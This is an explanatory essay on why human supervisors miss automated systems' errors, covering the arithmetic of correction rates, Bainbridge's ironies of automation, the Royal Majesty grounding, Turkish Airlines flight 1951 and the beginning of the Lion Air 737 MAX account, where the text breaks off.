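# When Machines Make Mistakes No Person Would and Their Human Supervisors Miss Them

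## How a person and a machine can fail together

Many automated systems are supervised by a person whose job is to notice when they go wrong. Pilots watch autopilots, drivers watch cars that steer themselves, and doctors read scans with software that marks suspicious areas. Regulators rely on this supervision for safety. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. But people have missed machines' errors, including some that look absurd in hindsight.

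The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. Less than an hour later, the cable to its satellite-navigation (GPS) antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone, and the autopilot kept steering by those estimates without correcting for wind or current. Two abbreviations on the receiver's small screen, "DR" and "SOL", marked the change, but no officer noticed them for more than 34 hours. On the second evening the lookouts reported high red lights off the port side, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. At 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian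 Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

Any of the officers could have done the job the machine was failing at. A navigator who loses the satellite signal knows that the position is now a guess, and looks for a buoy or takes a fix from another instrument. The ship carried such an instrument, a Loran-C radio receiver, which showed the right position after the grounding.

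### Counting the errors

Counting failures like this one requires a few terms. The *supervisor* is the person responsible for noticing and correcting a machine's errors, whether a pilot, driver, test operator, doctor or rater. An *error profile* is the pattern of which cases a person or machine gets wrong, as distinct from how many. A *joint failure* occurs when the machine errs and the supervisor does not correct the error in time. The *correction rate* is how often the supervisor is right when the machine is wrong. A *false override* occurs when the supervisor replaces a correct machine output with a wrong one.

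If a machine handles 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong, a supervisor with a correction rate of 30% corrects 60 of the errors and leaves 140. If the same supervisor also wrongly overrides 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs, that adds 98 new errors. The pair then makes 238 errors, 38 more than the machine would have made alone. With a correction rate of 90% and the same 98 false overrides, only 20 of the machine's errors would remain, and the total would fall to 118.

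In general, if the machine errs on E of N cases, the correction rate is c, and the supervisor falsely overrides a share f of the correct outputs, then

errors of the pair = E(1 − c) + (N − E)f.

The supervisor helps only if cE is larger than f(N − E). In the example, this means a correction rate above 49%.

The figure of 200 depends on the machine and the cases it handles. Gaube and colleagues name three factors that affect the correction rate: how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and how well the available interventions work. The overseer's effort also affects it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes cases in which people who overrated an AI reduced their effort and oversight, and includes that mechanism in a mathematical model of joint work. The 30% and 90% figures here are invented, but experiments with people checking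 AI answers have since measured real ones.

The 98 depends on how many outputs are correct and how readily the supervisor distrusts them. People can be quick to distrust. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites experiments from 2015 in which people grew especially averse to a forecasting algorithm after watching it work, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. A more suspicious supervisor catches more errors but also spoils more correct outputs. The supervisor can improve one rate without worsening the other only by getting better at telling errors from correct outputs.

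The more accurate the machine is, the less a supervisor can improve its results. If the machine errs on fewer than 100 of the 10,000 cases, a supervisor who corrects every error but also wrongly overrides 1% of the correct outputs adds more errors than they remove.

The arithmetic counts all errors equally, but in practice they are rarely equally serious. A supervisor who causes 98 needless stops and prevents 60 collisions raises the total number of errors but is still worth having.

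### Why a different error profile both helps and hurts

Suppose the 10,000 cases are yes-or-no questions, and the supervisor working alone would get 500 of them wrong. If those 500 include all 200 of the machine's errors, the supervisor's second opinion corrects none of them. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, only about 10 cases fall into both, and the supervisor alone would have correctly answered the other 190 that the machine got wrong. *Complementarity* is the gain available when two judges err on different cases and their answers can be combined. Researchers measure the overlap with a statistic called error consistency (κ), which is 0 when two observers share errors only as often as chance predicts and 1 when their errors coincide completely.

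In theory, a machine that errs where people don't is the best kind to pair with a person. Conversely, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) write in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that a person and an AI with the same factual knowledge and recall may do no better together on a knowledge test than either would alone.

To achieve this gain, the supervisor has to know when to overrule the machine. In the unrelated case the two judges disagree on about 680 questions, and the machine is right on 490 of those. A supervisor who always backed their own judgement would make 500 errors, compared with the machine's 200. To beat the machine, the supervisor must pick out the 190 disagreements in which the machine is wrong, which requires some idea of where it tends to fail. Such an idea is easier to form about a human colleague, because people usually find the same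 things hard. Anthis and colleagues give this predictability as the argument in favour of humanlike errors.

People seem to expect machines to fail on the problems that people find hard. In laboratory experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), ChatGPT's success on maths problems had no correlation with how hard people find them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty when they predicted which problems it would get right, and this mistaken belief could persist through many observations of its performance. One of the researchers said on the podcast Colloquy that people overestimate AI on easier problems and underestimate it on harder ones. This misdirects a supervisor's attention towards the hard cases and away from the easy ones, where a mistake would be simple to correct.

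People also tend to assume that a machine's skills go together as a person's do. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after they have seen evidence against it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses a made-up example to show why this does harm. One model can only do arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees that it can do advanced calculus will probably trust it with the simpler kind too, and so may get more wrong answers from it than from the first. The example is about people choosing what to hand over to a machine, but a supervisor choosing what to check faces much the same problem.

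Anthis and colleagues tested whether an AI tool's errors on easy tasks put people off more than its errors on hard ones. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. For some participants the failures were on the simplest diagrams, and for others on the most complex. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five, but it did not differ significantly between easy-task errors ($0.23) and hard-task errors ($0.25). The participants were buying help, not supervising the tool, so the result applies only loosely to supervisors. Still, it gives little support to the hope that people will take odd errors as a warning.

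### Bainbridge's argument

So far we have treated the supervisor's correction rate as fixed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation itself lowers that rate.

A designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator's two jobs are, broadly, to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails.

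Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. A once-experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated process may now be inexperienced at controlling it. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Bainbridge concludes that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less loaded with work than average, but that automation has the opposite effect.

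Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also rely on short-term knowledge of what the plant is doing now and what it will do next. Bainbridge notes that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this up. Someone who has to take over in seconds cannot do this and must act on minimal information.

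Bainbridge also thought it was unrealistic to expect an operator to monitor a machine. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator write a log doesn't solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

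When a computer makes decisions faster than a person and from more variables, Bainbridge writes, "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Even a fully alert operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

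Automatic control can also hide a fault. A controller that compensates for a developing problem keeps the readings steady until it can no longer do so, and by then the problem may be impossible to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" rather than decline gradually, as human performance does. The paper's last irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get the least practice.

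Most of this is reasoning from what psychologists then knew about skill and attention, supported by a few experiments. In a 2017 paper also called *Ironies of Automation*, Barry Strauch compared Bainbridge's account with later accidents and found close matches. He had worked for the NTSB and had helped investigate several of the accidents. On one cruise ship, a second mate took the wheel from an automated navigation system because its turns seemed too large to him. He did not know that two senior officers had chosen settings that caused the turns. His steering made the swings larger, until the ship heeled over by 24 degrees and 298 people were injured. Bainbridge had warned that an operator who takes over may make the process oscillate and be unable to tell whether the system or his own action is to blame.

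Bainbridge's description of a hidden fault also more or less fits what happened to a Boeing 747 in 1985. The aircraft lost power in one of its four engines, and the autopilot held the course with larger and larger inputs until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft then went into a steep spiral dive, and the pilots recovered it only after it had fallen several miles and was seconds from hitting the sea.

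Strauch adds ironies that came to light later. In three airliner accidents over about 30 years, pilots failed to monitor their airspeed after leaving it to the automation. The failure recurred even though the industry circulates accident reports widely and normally changes its training and procedures after each accident. Operators can also qualify on a system without understanding everything it does, because designers add functions faster than companies train people to use them. Strauch concludes that the ironies remain unresolved and will probably stay so as long as imperfect systems need people standing by.

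He also reports that accidents became rarer over the same period. In 1983 the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year. When he wrote, the country's most recent fatal accident involving a commercial jet had been in 2013. This is compatible with Bainbridge's argument, which implies that people will be badly placed to help when automation fails, but not how often it will fail. Accident files are not enough to determine how badly placed people are, since the files omit the times when somebody took over and all went well.

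### Four terms for what goes wrong

Researchers have several names for the ways supervisors fail, and people often use these names loosely. Three of these kinds of failure occurred on the Royal Majesty.

A *mental model* is the supervisor's working idea of what the machine does, what inputs it uses, and when it fails. The ship's officers relied on an alarm to warn them of bad position data, and they probably took its silence to mean that the satellite position was good. The alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning and sounded if the two differed by more than 200 metres. The officers' model left out what happened when the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning as well. Both positions then came from the same speed and heading data, so they agreed almost perfectly even though both were wrong, and the alarm stayed silent.

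Supervisors are not always responsible for their own faulty models of a machine. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke points out that a product's design or name can encourage such models, as with Tesla's "Autopilot", and so can training that does not match the machine.

*Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually worked. The ship's GPS had performed well for three and a half years, and the NTSB concluded that the officers may have thought it unnecessary to use two independent sources of position. The master required them to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plots did not independently check its accuracy.

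*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. When the lookouts reported the red lights, the second officer kept trusting the display. About an hour later, he told the master that he had seen a buoy the ship should have passed, although he had not. He later explained that he had checked the GPS and the ship was on track. He still took no action after a report of blue and white water ahead. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the bias into errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction from it.

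Complacency and automation bias overlap, and Kahn and colleagues count reduced vigilance as part of automation bias. One way to tell them apart is to imagine showing the supervisor the contrary evidence. The problem was complacency if the supervisor would then correct the mistake, and automation bias if they would still side with the machine. The second officer heard his lookouts, so his failure was at least partly automation bias.

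*Automation surprise* is the discovery that a machine is doing something its user neither ordered nor expected. In July 2013, the pilots of a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco reduced thrust by hand. As Strauch recounts, this put the autothrottle, which normally holds the selected speed, into a mode in which it no longer controlled speed. Neither the pilots nor their instructors knew this could happen. The pilots noticed the low airspeed only seconds before the aircraft struck the edge of the runway, and three people died. Such a surprise reveals a faulty mental model, sometimes too late to correct the problem. These pilots could have added power if they had noticed a minute earlier.

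### Why would anyone miss an absurd error?

Absurd errors should be the easiest to catch. If supervisors working alone would get a case right nearly every time, they could in principle correct nearly all of the machine's errors on such cases. When they correct far fewer, the reason can't be that they don't know how to do the task.

The supervisor may not have been looking, or the error may not have seemed absurd given what the supervisor could see. An error of seventeen miles is absurd to anyone who can see both the ship's true position and the displayed one, but the master of the Royal Majesty checked a map that showed his ship within 200 metres of its planned track. A supervisor may also see the error and defer to the machine anyway. Cooke describes an experiment with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft, in which a confederate of the researchers played an artificial teammate that made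 mistakes. Some participants decided that they themselves must be at fault, since the AI should know the task better than they did. Other supervisors may recognise the error a few seconds too late to act.

These explanations call for different remedies. A louder alarm may help someone who has stopped looking, but does little for someone who has heard the warning and still believes the machine.

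## Turkish Airlines flight 1951 (2009): an autothrottle that began landing in mid-air

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people aboard died, including all three pilots. During the approach, one instrument showed the aircraft's height as −8 feet when it was about 2,000 feet up. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, relied on that instrument and cut the engines to idle, as it normally does just before touchdown. The pilots did not correct this for about a minute and a half, and by then the aircraft was close to stalling.

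The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737 and was instructing the first officer, who was flying. The first officer had about 4,000 hours in the Turkish Air Force, but this was his 17th supervised airline flight. Because he was still in training, a safety pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed. All three people supervising the machine were qualified, and investigators found no sign that any of them was tired or ill.

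### A height of minus eight feet

A radio altimeter measures height by timing a radio signal's trip to the ground and back. The 737-800 has two, and its autothrottle uses the left-hand one unless that altimeter's computer detects a fault. The left-hand altimeter on this flight began giving wrong heights soon after take-off, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). Its computer labelled these readings normal, so no warning appeared and the autothrottle never switched to the right-hand altimeter. The Board could not find out why the altimeter went wrong.

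The autothrottle has a mode called "retard flare" for the last 27 feet of a landing. It closes the throttles while the autopilot raises the nose (the "flare"), so that the aircraft settles onto the runway. The mode starts when four conditions hold: the radio height is below 27 feet, the wing flaps are extended more than 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is not holding or moving to a selected altitude. The false reading met the first condition, and the pilots met the other three during normal landing preparations.

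No pilot would have believed a reading of −8 feet, because an aircraft in flight cannot be underground. The pressure altimeters showed about 2,000 feet, and the right radio altimeter was also correct. This autothrottle did not compare the two radio altimeters, and it accepted −8 because the value fell within the altimeter's permitted range. Some newer 737s had software that blocked the mode if the two radio heights differed by more than 20 feet, but that software could not run on this aircraft or on about 1,200 others with the older equipment.

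The right-hand autopilot was active and received the correct height from the right-hand altimeter, so it went on following the glide path, the sloping radio beam that leads down to the runway. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept raising the nose to get enough lift to stay on the beam. The aircraft therefore kept to its path while losing the speed it needed to stay there, which was the kind of hidden fault that Bainbridge had warned about.

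### The last two minutes

An air traffic controller had turned the aircraft towards the runway only about 5.5 nautical miles out and left it at 2,000 feet. This put it about 170 feet above the glide path, so the crew had to descend steeply to reach the path while also slowing down. More than half of the approaches to that runway involved a similarly short turn.

The Board also commissioned a study of the pilots' behaviour, *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), which reconstructed the approach as the pilots would have experienced it. The table combines its chronology with the Board's. Times are local, and heights and speeds are approximate.

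| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:23:49 | 2,000 | 185 | The crew set the flaps to position 15. |
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 | 175 | The aircraft lines up with the runway, above the glide path. |
| 10:24:13 | 2,000 | 168 | The crew select a descent of 1,400 feet per minute. A second later the throttles close and the display changes to "RETARD". |
| 10:24:36 | – | – | The safety pilot says that they have a radio altimeter failure. |
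| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | The autopilot captures the glide path. |
| 10:25:04 | 1,000 | 160 | The captain calls "one thousand feet". |
| 10:25:10 | 900 | 158 | The crew set the flaps to 40 for landing, and soon afterwards select a speed of 144 knots. |
| 10:25:19 | 800 | just above 144 | The captain starts the landing checklist. |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | The speed drops below the selected value. |
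| 10:25:38 | – | 126 | The box around the speed reading turns amber and flashes. |
| 10:25:47 | 460 | 107 | The stick shaker, which vibrates the control columns, warns of a stall. |
| 10:25:56 | 350 | – | The throttles reach the full-thrust position. |
| 10:26:02 | 0 | – | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the ground. |

The first officer seems to have reacted to the stick shaker within a second by pushing the throttles forward. The captain then took control, and the first officer probably let go. But the autothrottle was still in its landing mode, which pulls the throttles back whenever nobody is holding them forward, and it returned them to idle in about a second. One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle, but seven seconds passed before anyone pushed the throttles forward again.

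By then the aircraft had stalled at between 400 and 450 feet. Boeing's flight tests indicate that recovery from a full stall takes 500 to 800 feet of height. The Board's simulator tests showed that the crew could still have saved the aircraft by applying full thrust as soon as the stick shaker started. The captain had last been required to practise this about 13 years earlier, when he qualified on the 737.

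### Seventy seconds in which idle thrust looked right

Dekker's explanation starts with the crew's need to descend and slow down at the same time, which a 737 has trouble doing. They expected the throttles to close when they began the descent, and the throttles did close. The speed then changed roughly as they would have expected, rising a little in the steep descent and, once the aircraft was on the glide path, falling towards 160 knots and then towards 144.

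The only direct sign of the autothrottle's mistake was the word "RETARD" at the top of each pilot's main display. That word stands for two different modes. The one used in an ordinary descent closes the throttles, then gives way to another mode in which the pilots can move the throttles by hand and the autothrottle still protects against flying too slowly. The other, retard flare, holds the throttles closed and gives no such protection. In a normal automatic landing the word "FLARE" would also appear, but that label came from the autopilot's side of the system, which had the correct height, so it was not displayed. A pilot who read the display would therefore have seen a word that matched what the crew wanted the engines to do.

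For the type of descent the crew had selected, the display should have read "MCP SPD", not either kind of "RETARD". "MCP SPD" means that the autothrottle is holding the speed set on the control panel. Dekker thinks that a first officer on his 17th flight was unlikely to recall this readily. That is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the captain, who had flown the 737 since 1996 and had probably selected the descent himself.

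More likely, nobody read the word. Dekker cites an eye-tracking study he co-authored, which followed crews on 12 flights. The crews never looked at the mode display for about 40% of mode changes, and followed the official checking procedure for only 29 of 512. In another experiment he cites, pilots missed even more of the automatic changes they didn't expect. When the label changed to "RETARD", the captain was probably setting the rate of descent and watching the glide path marker on the other side of the screen. No pilot called out the new mode. The airline's manual required this, but its 737 pilots followed two different customs, and one group only checked the display silently.

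Pilots and researchers call this kind of problem mode confusion. Usually, a pilot gives a command that suits the mode the machine appears to be in, and the machine responds unexpectedly because it is in another. On flight 1951, however, the autothrottle was in the wrong mode but did what the pilots wanted for over a minute, so they couldn't have recognized its absurd error from the way the aircraft flew.

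### The signs that never came

At 10:25:23 the speed reached 144 knots. It should have stopped falling, the throttles should have moved forward, and the label should have changed, but none of this happened. To catch the error at that moment, a pilot had to notice that these changes had not happened.

Dekker argues that people are very bad at noticing such non-events. Perception is tuned to change, so something that continues doesn't attract attention. It is even harder to notice when the observer asked for it. The crew had ordered the drop in speed and now had to notice that it had gone on too long. They had no reason to expect that the autothrottle would fail to stop it.

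Both reports describe about 100 seconds of slowing. Dekker estimates that everything looked normal for the first 70 seconds and that the crew could have noticed a problem in the last 30, while the Board gives 75 and 25. The recorded times come to 70 and 24 seconds, so the crew had slightly less time to notice than Dekker estimates.

Dekker's argument explains the beginning of those 24 seconds better than the end. He writes that the crew could discover the problem only through a lack of change in the aircraft's behaviour, but during the last 15 seconds before the stick shaker, the nose rose from its usual 5 degrees or so to about 10. For the last nine seconds, the box around the speed also flashed amber. Dekker suggests that the autopilot's nose-up adjustments may have seemed normal because a 737 makes one at 400 feet during an automatic approach, but on this flight they began at about 750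 feet.

Both reports use the checklist to explain why the crew missed these changes. The captain was reading it aloud from a large laminated card. Dekker tried this in a 737 cockpit and found that one of the most natural places to hold the card blocks the captain's view of the speed. The first officer was answering, so he had to look around the cockpit at levers and lights. They had just spent about nine seconds arming the speed brakes, which showed a green light for "armed" and an amber one for "do not arm" at the same time. The safety pilot, whose job was to catch what the others missed, was telling the cabin crew to sit down.

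The captain called out "five hundred feet" during this time, so he did look at an instrument display. The main display shows altitude on the right and speed on the left, at the same height. The speed would have read about 125 knots, 19 below the selected speed, and the box around it had probably just started flashing. Older cockpits showed speed on a round dial, and pilots could tell from the angle of the needle whether it was roughly right. This cockpit used a moving vertical strip of numbers, which takes longer to read.

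The Board still concluded that it was "not clear" why the crew missed the loss of speed. The voice recording contains no hint that any of the pilots saw the signs before the stick shaker activated, although Lacagnina (2010), summarising the report for the Flight Safety Foundation, writes that they "did not heed" them. They may have been looking elsewhere for the whole 24 seconds, or one of them may have looked at the speed reading without taking it in.

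### A known fault with unknown consequences

The crew knew something was wrong with the left radio altimeter. At about 8,000 feet, the horn that warns pilots when they try to land with the wheels up had sounded, and the captain had said "radio altimeter". The safety pilot mentioned the problem again 22 seconds after the throttles closed. The captain answered with a drawn-out "okay" and called the control tower.

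The pilots had identified the left altimeter as faulty but didn't know that the autothrottle depended on it. The autothrottle on this aircraft took its height from that altimeter no matter which autopilot was flying, an arrangement left over from the original 737, whose designers had given priority to the captain's instruments. Pilots could not find this in their manuals or training. According to the manual, "two independent radio altimeters" supplied the two flight control computers, one for each autopilot. According to a training course, the autothrottle took its commands from those computers. A pilot would naturally conclude that with the right autopilot engaged, a fault in the left altimeter did not matter. Boeing published the actual arrangement in a bulletin about three weeks after the crash.

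Besides the horn and the amber light, the altimeter caused other odd symptoms. The left autopilot would not engage, and the bars that show a pilot how to steer disappeared from the captain's display. None of these symptoms suggested a problem with the engines. The pilots' manuals did not link the horn or the missing bars to the altimeter. The horn also stopped once the wheels were down, so the problem would have seemed to be gone.

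Dekker also suggests that the crew may have set up the cockpit to protect the flight from the faulty altimeter. The timeline makes this unlikely. The right autopilot had been on since departure, as was the airline's custom when the first officer was flying. At 10:22:59 the crew tried to engage the left one as well, which they probably would not have done if they were trying to isolate the left side. Dekker's more modest claim, that the crew had good reason to believe the right autopilot made the fault harmless, is better supported and would explain why the captain was so calm about it. The Board accepts that the crew had a faulty mental model and says they could not have been expected to work out the danger.

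### Should the crew have abandoned the landing?

The Board's main criticism of the crew is that the captain should have gone around, meaning given up the landing and climbed away, whether or not the crew could have understood the fault. When flying in cloud, Turkish Airlines crews had to go around if the aircraft was not fully ready to land by 1,000 feet. The Board lists four requirements that flight 1951 did not meet at that height: the flaps were not yet in their landing position, the engines were at idle, the crew had not completed the landing checklist, and the speed was too high.

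This would have worked. The captain called 1,000 feet 19 seconds before the speed dropped below the selected value and 43 seconds before the stick shaker activated. The Board names the go-around button as one of the ways the crew could have continued the flight safely, and they needed to know only that they were behind schedule to press it.

Dekker replies that the question comes from hindsight, and that saying what a crew should have done does not explain what they did. He argues that the unread checklist was the only failing the crew must have known about, and perhaps the weakest reason to go around. Many crews in this position finish the checklist and almost always land safely. He adds that the limit is 500 feet when the pilots can see the runway, and that this crew could see it and had finished the checklist by then.

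The timeline does not support all of this. The captain called for landing flaps about five seconds after calling 1,000 feet, so he knew they were not set. Nobody on the recording says the runway is in sight. When the captain called 500 feet, the crew had still not done the last checklist item, warning the cabin crew. According to the Board, they missed the second limit as well as the first.

Dekker's argument is stronger on the other two requirements. The speed was about 160 knots and the limit was 159, a difference no crew would treat as an emergency. The idle engines seemed normal, for the reasons he gives. He is also right about ordinary practice. The Board itself cites Flight Safety Foundation research which found that crews decide whether to go around based more on whether a landing still looks possible than on formal criteria. This makes the captain's decision understandable, but it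 also means that the go-around rule, which could have saved this flight without anyone understanding the fault, is a weaker safeguard than it appears in the manual.

### Boeing's expectation that pilots would notice

Boeing had already considered this failure in 2004, when its safety review board discussed two cases from the previous year in which a negative altimeter reading had set off retard flare, one at 2,100 feet and one at 1,200. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, the company decided it was not a safety problem. As the Board understands it, Boeing thought the failure was very unlikely below 500 feet and expected that higher up, the pilots would have enough warnings to step in and land safely.

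Experience seemed to support this. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) said that every other crew that had faced similar altimeter problems had dealt with them. Retard flare had even started too early on two recent flights of the same aircraft, and both crews had landed safely. In the previous section's terms, the correction rate had been very high.

But the rate depends on how different the error looks from what the crew wants. If the throttles close when the pilots need power, the speed soon drops when it shouldn't. On flight 1951 they closed when the pilots wanted idle thrust. Boeing was counting on the aircraft's height to give the crew time, but it helped little because the aircraft had descended from 2,000 feet to 750 before its speed fell below what it should have been.

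Boeing also had little idea how often the altimeters failed. In 2008 it received 15 reports of altimeter errors that affected the automatic flight system, two of which involved retard flare. It later estimated that altimeters had given a wrong height with no failure warning 456 times that year. The accident aircraft alone had recorded 148 wrong heights in ten months. The crews in that aircraft's two earlier retard flare incidents had not filed reports, because the fault did not recur on the way home or could not be reproduced on the ground. Faults that pilots handle successfully can easily go unreported, which gives the manufacturer less reason to fix them. The Board says more reports might have led Boeing to look at the problem again.

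After the crash, the Board asked Boeing to consider a procedure for altimeter failures in flight. Since 2004, a guide used before departure had included an instruction not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for landing if a radio altimeter was out of order. Boeing declined to extend this to failures in the air, partly because a checklist has to start from a failure that the crew can readily identify, and this one produced no alert. In 2004, however, Boeing's view had been that pilots had enough warnings. Both can be true, since the pilots had signs that their speed was low but no alert identifying the cause. The Board thought that Boeing should have informed pilots of the problem in 2004, through a bulletin if a checklist was unsuitable.

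### What the Board recommended, and Dekker's objection

Several of the Board's recommendations were meant to help crews catch the error or survive it. The Board asked Boeing and the American and European regulators to study an audible low-speed warning, and to require it if it proved effective. Such a warning could alert pilots who are looking at a checklist. The Board also recommended that airlines have crews practise stall recovery regularly, and that Boeing revise its recovery procedure, which did not make clear enough that the autothrottle might work against the pilot.

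To address the fault itself, the Board also asked Boeing to make the radio altimeters more reliable, and asked the regulators to ensure that the autothrottle's response to false heights was corrected. Boeing said it would look into adding a comparison of the two altimeters to the older autothrottles. In the Board's tests, however, even the newer software with this comparison did not always prevent an unwanted retard flare.

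Dekker, who had finished his report ten months earlier, objected to the advice Boeing gave airlines after the crash, which in his words told crews to "mistrust their machine and to stare harder at it". He pointed to research in which people were poor at spotting failures in automation that had been consistently reliable, and training made no significant difference. This captain had thousands of hours with a system that almost always worked. Even if pilots could watch more closely, Dekker argued, the advice left a "single-failure pathway" in place, because one altimeter could still close the throttles on its own. Similarly, a single faulty sensor later set off the errors that brought down two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft.

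## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes (2018 and 2019): a design that counted on pilots to catch its error

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, just over four months apart, killed 346 people. In each, one faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly during an ordinary climb. On flight 1951, the autothrottle's error had looked right to the pilots. The MAX pilots knew almost at once that something was wrong, but they had to fight it without being able to tell what it was.

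### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to lower the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to the NTSB's September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were retracted, and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold that depended on speed.

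The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read 20 degrees too high, its readings indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall throughout a normal climb.

In Boeing's first design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit at those speeds to 2.5 degrees, a movement that took about ten seconds. The cockpit scale for the stabiliser runs from 0, fully nose-down, to about 17. The MAX flights described here began their climbs at around 5 or 6, so MCAS could move the stabiliser to 0 on its third activation if nobody intervened.

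Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But using the switches reset MCAS, and if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released them. Boeing assumed that pilots would use the switches to bring the aircraft fully back into balance each time. If they brought it only partway back, the next activation started with the aircraft already out of balance.

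On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that cutoff whenever MCAS was active. The flight manual and crew training did not mention MCAS.

### The crew who landed

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a MAX that was less than three months old. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal this. The aircraft left for Jakarta that night.

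The captain's stick shaker started at lift-off and continued for the whole 96-minute flight. Alerts appeared because the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain compared both displays with the standby instruments, decided his own was wrong, and gave the first officer control. As he looked down for the handbook, an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat told him the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the control column was heavy.

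After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain decided that he had a runaway stabiliser, a known failure for which pilots memorise a procedure. He used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. A few minutes later he switched the motor back on, and the problem returned almost immediately. He cut the power again, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight to Jakarta.

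The captain had found the right remedy but not the cause. He wrote in his report to the airline that the speed trim system, an older function that moves the same stabiliser, was "running to the wrong direction", and he suspected that the difference in the speed readings was the cause. He entered the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light in the maintenance log, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the left-hand air-pressure modules, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft. The airline's safety department acknowledged the captain's report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft had crashed with another crew.

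An alert could have pointed the engineers to the sensor. Boeing had meant every MAX to show it when the two angle-of-attack readings differed by 10 degrees or more, but the software showed it only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. About 80% of airlines, including Lion Air, had not bought one. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

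### Lion Air flight 610

The aircraft took off from Jakarta at 6:20 on the morning of 29 October with 189 people aboard. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted. Within 45 seconds the first officer had called out four alerts. About a minute after take-off the captain asked for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer took more than three and a half minutes to find the checklist and start reading it.

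MCAS first activated two minutes after lift-off, when the crew retracted the flaps. The captain asked for the flaps again, and MCAS soon stopped. The flaps stayed out for almost two minutes. The crew then retracted them without discussing it, and MCAS resumed. Nobody on the voice recording connected the flaps with the problem.

For more than five minutes the captain answered each activation with nose-up trim, about 20 times, and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. If we count each activation as a separate error, he corrected nearly all of them. But he never disconnected the motor, so he had to correct the same fault again about every 15 seconds. Meanwhile the controllers, who knew only that the flight had a "flight control problem", gave the crew seven new headings in about five minutes. The first officer was still working through the airspeed checklist, which matched the alerts on the screen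 but had no step that would stop the stabiliser.

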